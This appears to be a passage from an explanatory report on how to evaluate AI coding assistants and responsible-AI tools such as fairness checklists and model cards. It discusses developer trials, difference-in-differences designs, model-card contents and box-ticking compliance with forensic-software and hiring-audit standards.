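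The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools, and METR thinks AI probably does speed developers up now. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable because too many developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Some ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard for them to tell how long each task took.

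Some of this had happened in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR could assign each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI, which would remove the reason for holding tasks back. But even more people might then refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. A set list of tasks or shorter sessions with higher pay might work better. An evaluator of a fairness toolkit is more likely to have the opposite problem, that people who are given the tool don't use it.

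People's own estimates have meanwhile become more optimistic. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that isn't much needed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

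Logs of developers' work are more objective than self-reports, but they may only record activity. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said that AI had increased their productivity, and logs showed that AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 for non-users. The survey and the logs are consistent, but neither shows whether developers finished useful programs.

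*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. Ten months later, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The researchers estimated that AI accounted for only part of this increase. They compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and their main estimate of AI's effect was 1.46 times.

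Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools. Two stricter methods estimated average gains of only about 14% and 18% over the whole period, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. This is plausible, but a randomised trial would have left less room for dispute.

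The researchers also checked whether developers had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers had not, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The extra work fell to reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring about obvious mistakes but provides little evidence about subtler ones.

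Demirer and colleagues measured the same developers at several stages, and the effect shrank at almost every one. The table lists their results alongside those of the other studies. The studies covered different people, tools and periods, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same study.

| What the researchers measured | Study | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' belief about their speed | METR, 2025 trial | 20% faster |
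| Time that the tasks took | METR, 2025 trial | 19% longer |
| Workers' estimate of their speed | METR, 2026 survey | 3 times |
| Workers' estimate of the value of their work | METR, 2026 survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pull requests | He and colleagues | 1.46 times |
| Lines of code | Demirer and colleagues | 17.3 times |
| Commits | Demirer and colleagues | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Demirer and colleagues | 2.5 times |
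| Releases of finished software | Demirer and colleagues | 1.3 times |

The equivalents for a fairness toolkit would be a data scientist's feeling that her model is fairer, the number of fairness metrics she calculated, and the error rates of the model her company launches. If these measures differ as much as they do for coding, an evaluator who doesn't measure the error rates could get even the direction of the effect wrong. Coding is also the easier case for self-report, because developers experience the time they save.

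### A changing tool and a missing organisation

Critics of experiments object that a trial has to test a fixed version of a tool while its makers keep improving it. By the time METR published its first result, the participant who had held back tasks found the newest models vastly more capable than those of a few months earlier. The objection is strong for tools built on language models, such as Farsight and Petri, but weak for a datasheet, which is a list of questions. An evaluator can fix the version for a short study and repeat the study when the tool changes substantially. In a longer study, she can test the effect of offering the toolkit with its updates, since that is what a company would adopt. She can also try to find out which part of the tool helps, because a benefit that comes from telling people to compare error rates should persist even if the dashboard changes.

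Short experiments also test people before they have learned to use the tool. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and had roughly doubled after nine months of use. A one-day trial could have measured only the initial increase. People might also get more out of responsible-AI tools with practice, or they might stop paying attention to them.

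The other objection is that an experiment removes the organisation, with its deadlines, managers and office politics. Boyd replies that a basketball coach can learn a lot about players by watching them practise without an audience or a league. Her engineers worked on their own computers with their usual software, so the experiment was fairly close to their normal work. This is a good defence of her experiment, because one person can notice a problem alone. The defence doesn't extend to getting the problem fixed because, as one of her participants said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

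Randomly assigning the tool to teams inside a working company tests it under real managers and deadlines, but may still not show what would happen if every team had it. If the software company had given AI to one developer in ten, the reviewers would hardly have noticed the extra code, and the trial would have missed the doubling of their workload. A fairness toolkit could similarly overload a company's lawyers if every team used it.

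## Following the tool into teams and organisations

A data scientist in an experiment only has to find a disparity, but at work she also needs time to use the toolkit, authority to act on the result and a reason to make the effort. If she lacks any of these, a tool that did well in a study can still fail.

### Time, authority and a reason to act

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) encountered all three obstacles while designing a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, a project they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops, in which participants marked the items their teams would find easy or difficult.

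Time was short everywhere. "I get paid to go fast," said one participant, whose competitors released something every week. Another said that overloaded teams first drop whatever isn't part of the official process.

Few participants had the authority to stop a release. One participant could raise concerns only by being "this annoying squeaky wheel", because the process had no set point for raising them. The participant's chief technology officer had told staff to think about ethics, but the participant couldn't make a thousand people do so. The best option was to write a list of questions and hope that managers would make people use it.

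Teams also often lacked a reason to act, because companies judged them by metrics that fairness work didn't improve. One participant suggested sending a vice-president a quarterly chart that marked each product manager's fairness work red, yellow or green. Others worried that managers already had good reasons to look as if they had done the right thing.

Participants thought a checklist could help by making awkward questions routine, so that nobody would be seen as a troublemaker for asking them. One had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users, where teams that once released products despite known problems now hold those products back. Checklists have had mixed results in other industries. Airline pilots skipped items that seemed redundant and missed critical actions, and surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Where hospitals introduced them, nurses felt more able to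 raise concerns.

Madaio and colleagues had only planned pilot studies of their checklist, so their paper is evidence about what practitioners expect, not about whether the checklist changes a product. It also shows which items a team is likely to drop. Participants found it hardest to consult the people affected and to monitor fairness after launch, even on teams that already monitored speed and revenue.

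In a follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt such a checklist to their own work. Adapting it is sensible, but an evaluator then has to record each team's version, because a team that has deleted the two hardest items can still report that it uses the checklist.

The obstacles from 2020 remain. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible-AI work lost out to other priorities. Product teams set the deadlines and budgets, responsible-AI teams were short of staff, and leaders objected when the work would cost money or delay a launch. These problems were worse at startups than at large companies. The figure counts studies, not companies. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI may also be the ones most frustrated by its low status, but few complaints recur so often in this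 literature.

According to Deng and colleagues, studies since 2023 describe more dedicated roles and more routine fairness testing, and a few companies now count good documentation towards staff performance targets. Practitioners also win support by pointing to regulations, or to customers who ask for explanations. An evaluator should therefore note, for every team, how many hours it had for the tool, who could delay a release, and what the manager's bonus or promotion depended on. Otherwise she may blame the toolkit for a failure that would have happened with any toolkit.

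### Five ways to study a tool at work

The weakest design is a case study, which follows one team or a few in detail. It's good at showing how something happens. In a field study that Deng and colleagues describe, Passi and Jackson found that practitioners had kept poor records of how they chose a model's inputs and measures, and later had trouble explaining its outputs. That finding could help someone design a documentation template. A case study can also refute a theory of change, if the team reads the warning and launches anyway. But when the team does well, nobody knows what it would have done without the tool.

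Usage logs cover many more teams, and interviews help explain what the logs show. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 teams ran a fairness toolkit, 45 of them in the two days before launch. The evaluator might learn from interviews that those 45 ran it because the legal department wanted a printout. Managers shouldn't see individual records, or people may open the toolkit just for show.

A before-and-after comparison measures how much the same teams changed after a tool was introduced. It can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in between, which is a serious weakness in a field that is changing anyway. Another study in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they had noticed a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. A company that bought a toolkit in 2021 could easily have mistaken that shift for the toolkit's effect.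 Taking several measurements both before and after the introduction helps, because a jump in the month of introduction is more convincing than a steady climb that started a year earlier.

Difference-in-differences is stronger because it subtracts the change in similar teams that don't have the tool. Giving every team the tool eventually, at randomly assigned times, is stronger still.

### A worked example of difference-in-differences

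Suppose a company gives a fairness toolkit to 40 product teams in January and makes another 40 wait. The evaluator measures the share of releases for which the team ran a subgroup test, which checks the model's errors separately for groups such as women and men. She compares the last quarter before January with the third quarter after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the toolkit | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
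| Teams still waiting | 25% | 40% | +15 points |

Estimated effect = (50 − 20) − (40 − 25) = 15 points

If she had looked only at the teams with the toolkit, she would have credited it with 30 points. Comparing the two groups only at the end would have given her an estimate of ten points, because the toolkit teams started five points behind.

The estimate assumes that, without the toolkit, the first group would also have risen by 15 points, from 20% to 35%. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the evaluator can look for signs that the assumption is wrong, starting with earlier quarters. If the two groups had been moving in step for a year or two, the assumption is plausible. If the first group had already been gaining five points a quarter on the second, three more quarters of that trend would produce the whole estimated effect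 of 15 points, and the toolkit may have had no effect.

She can also run the calculation on something that a fairness toolkit shouldn't affect, such as the share of releases with a security test. If that also shows a 15-point effect, the first group probably got a stricter manager or a new testing rule. She should also ask what else happened to only one group in those months, such as a regulator's letter in March, because the earlier data wouldn't show it.

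The estimated effect also depends on whether the evaluator measures change in percentage points or in proportion to the starting rate. The waiting teams' rate rose by 15 points, which was 60% of where it started. If the toolkit teams' rate would have risen by the same proportion without the toolkit, it would have reached 32%, and the effect would be 18 points. The difference between the two estimates is small here but can be large when the groups start far apart, so the evaluator should choose the scale before she sees the results.

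Her margin of error depends mainly on the number of teams, not the number of releases. If the change varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 points, 40 teams in each group give a margin of about nine points either way. With ten teams in each group, the margin would be about 19 points, so she couldn't tell the 15-point effect from zero.

Even a reliable 15-point difference would measure only an intermediate outcome, because a team can run a subgroup test and ignore the result. She would also want to count the disparities that teams found and fixed.

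The weakness in this example is how the company chose the first 40 teams. If their managers volunteered, those teams may have been about to start testing anyway. The company could avoid this problem by dividing its 80 teams into four groups of 20 and drawing lots to decide which group starts in each quarter. In any quarter, the evaluator compares the teams that have started with those still waiting. Managers may accept this more readily than a trial that permanently denies some teams the tool, and the trainers can't train all 80 teams at once anyway.

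If teams start using the toolkit on staggered dates, there is no group without it to compare against after the last one starts. Comparing later teams with the earliest ones can understate the toolkit's effect, because the earliest teams may still be improving with practice. If they are gaining five points a quarter from the toolkit, a later group's 15-point jump in one quarter will look like ten.

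### What public records reveal about model cards

Outsiders can rarely see how a company uses a tool, but some tools leave public evidence of their use. A model card is a short document that describes how developers trained and tested a model, what it is for and where it fails. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, encourages them to add one. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues collected all 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. The models with cards made up about 43% of the models on the site but 90.5% of the downloads.

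Adoption was therefore good where it mattered most. The contents were less encouraging:

| Section of the card | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model and left out where it might fail. The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling over time. Liang and colleagues detected each section by searching for keywords, so their figures show whether a section exists but provide little evidence of its quality. Software for building models had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact automatically. This may be an easy way to inform readers, but it doesn't show that the developer thought about energy use.

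One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, then ran an experiment, writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none and spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (margin of error from 10.6% to 47.5%), with no clear change in the comparison group. In the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group.

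Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but this isn't very convincing. They added the two batches only a week apart, in the weeks of 7 and 14 November 2022, so the holiday on 24 November fell in both follow-up periods, and the comparison models were tracked over the same holiday. It is safer to conclude that a card may raise downloads but that 42 models were too few to settle it.

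Even with a bigger sample, downloads would be the wrong outcome to measure, because model cards are supposed to help people choose suitable models and avoid unsuitable ones. If a hospital reads that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" and chooses another, the card has worked as intended, but downloads fall. Downloads also rise when a careless developer picks the model because a long card looks professional. An evaluator could instead contact a sample of people who downloaded each model, ask them to name its main limitation, and have someone judge whether their use fits the card. This would take far more work than counting downloads, and many users wouldn't reply.

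*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later examined the contents of 100 cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% dealt with interpretability. These figures are not evidence of progress since 2022, because the later sample was small and chosen for variety, and the categories are different. But the preference for technical detail over warnings has evidently lasted.

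### Box-ticking and false assurance

Some practitioners who worked on the fairness checklist feared it could do harm by falsely reassuring people. One recalled colleagues who had ticked everything on a security checklist and wrongly believed they were safe.

Deng and colleagues call the organisational version symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees, forms and reviews that satisfy a rule but carries on as before. They draw on the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good conduct even where practices had not changed. The reviewers think something similar may already be happening in responsible AI, though they can't say how often.

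A study of forensic software shows how this can happen. Probabilistic genotyping software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it isn't. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 American laboratories use it. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, and since 2020 a national standard, ASB 018, has set out what those tests must include.

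The tests are mainly meant to find the kinds of sample on which the software is unreliable, so that the laboratory won't use it for them. In two federal prosecutions, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five published reports on STRmix, from four laboratories, with the standard. It concluded that all five could pass as compliant. But no laboratory had used the failures it observed to rule out any kind of sample.

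An analyst using the STRmix software has to tell it how many people's DNA is in a mixture, and a wrong number can spoil the result. In one New York test, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software wrongly excluded some of the real contributors. Two other laboratories avoided the problem by giving the software the true number, which no analyst would know in a real case. Maryland's laboratory found that the software wrongly excluded real contributors up to 16% of the time. The laboratory wrote that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never stated what it expected. An earlier New York report described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix".

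The standard's wording allows all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, and they can do either in a sentence or two. It refers to limitations but doesn't define them or require anyone to list them.

Jin and colleagues deliberately read each requirement as permissively as possible, and an official assessor might be stricter. Their study shows that laboratories could meet the standard without changing their habits, since the standard apparently had no influence on four of the five reports. It can't show that the standard made testing worse, because three of the reports are older than the standard and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. At least one federal court has counted compliance as a point in favour of admitting the software's results. Two members of the research team often testify as experts in such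 cases, which is a reason to check the team's interpretations. The team makes this easy by listing how it interpreted every requirement.

An evaluator who counted the bias audits published under New York City's hiring law would also learn very little about whether job applicants are better off. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Jin and colleagues draw on several studies of the law. In one, Wright and colleagues found that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. If an employer has published nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law, has decided that its software is exempt, or uses no such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Other researchers want a clearer definition of an independent auditor, and the research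 suggests that even an audit that meets the requirements may assess bias incompletely.

Stricter wording can help, but it can also stop a good auditor from using her judgment. As a sensible compromise, Jin and colleagues propose that a standard require each laboratory to state its own acceptable error rate before testing and to say afterwards whether the software met it, rather than set one rate for every laboratory. They also advise standards writers to work out the least someone could do to satisfy each requirement. An evaluator can test any checklist or template this way in an afternoon, by filling it in with as little effort as the wording allows and seeing whether it still passes.

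She can also test directly for false assurance. Suppose 60 managers each decide whether to approve a loan model with a planted fault, and half receive a completed fairness checklist that doesn't mention the fault. If 12 of the 30 managers without the checklist approve the model and 21 of the 30 with it do, the checklist has made the company less safe.

### Asking when a tool works

Workplaces differ so much that a single average effect may not help anyone decide whether to adopt a tool. A toolkit might raise subgroup testing by 15 points overall but do nothing for a company with no time to use it. Berman and colleagues suggest that where evaluators can't deal with every confounder, they could look for signs of the conditions under which a tool works instead of trying to measure one overall effect. They would then study the influence of a cautious company culture, for example, instead of controlling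 for it. They would do this mainly by watching teams use the tool at work.

A small research team with access to a few companies could follow this advice. The answer is more useful to a manager than an average would be, because it may point to something she can change, such as whether anyone has the power to delay a launch.

Evaluators give up the comparison with teams that lack the tool, so they cannot tell whether it had any effect. To see the problem in the toolkit example, suppose that the manager can delay a release in half the teams of each group.

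| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit, manager can delay | 35% | 65% | +30 points |
| Toolkit, manager cannot delay | 5% | 35% | +30 points |
| Waiting, manager can delay | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Waiting, manager cannot delay | 10% | 25% | +15 points |

The full table shows that the toolkit added 15 points both in teams whose managers had authority and in teams whose managers did not. Teams whose managers had authority did more testing throughout the study, with or without the toolkit. An observer who visited only the toolkit teams at the end would see 65% against 35% and wrongly conclude that the toolkit works best where managers have authority.

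Another problem is that, with 12 teams and 20 possible conditions, some conditions will match success by chance. Toolmakers can also blame any failure on a missing condition. And a company choosing between two toolkits has no common figure for comparing them. Berman and colleagues accept that researchers would still have to identify reliable indicators and check them across many kinds of organisation.

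Evaluators can combine the two approaches. Observation is a good way to find two or three conditions worth testing, such as a manager's authority or protected time. Evaluators can then record which teams meet each condition before any team gets the tool, stagger the start dates at random, and estimate the effect separately for teams with and without each condition. Even if half the teams meet a condition, detecting a 15-point difference in effect between the two groups takes about four times as many teams as detecting a single 15-point effect, so several companies would probably have to take part.
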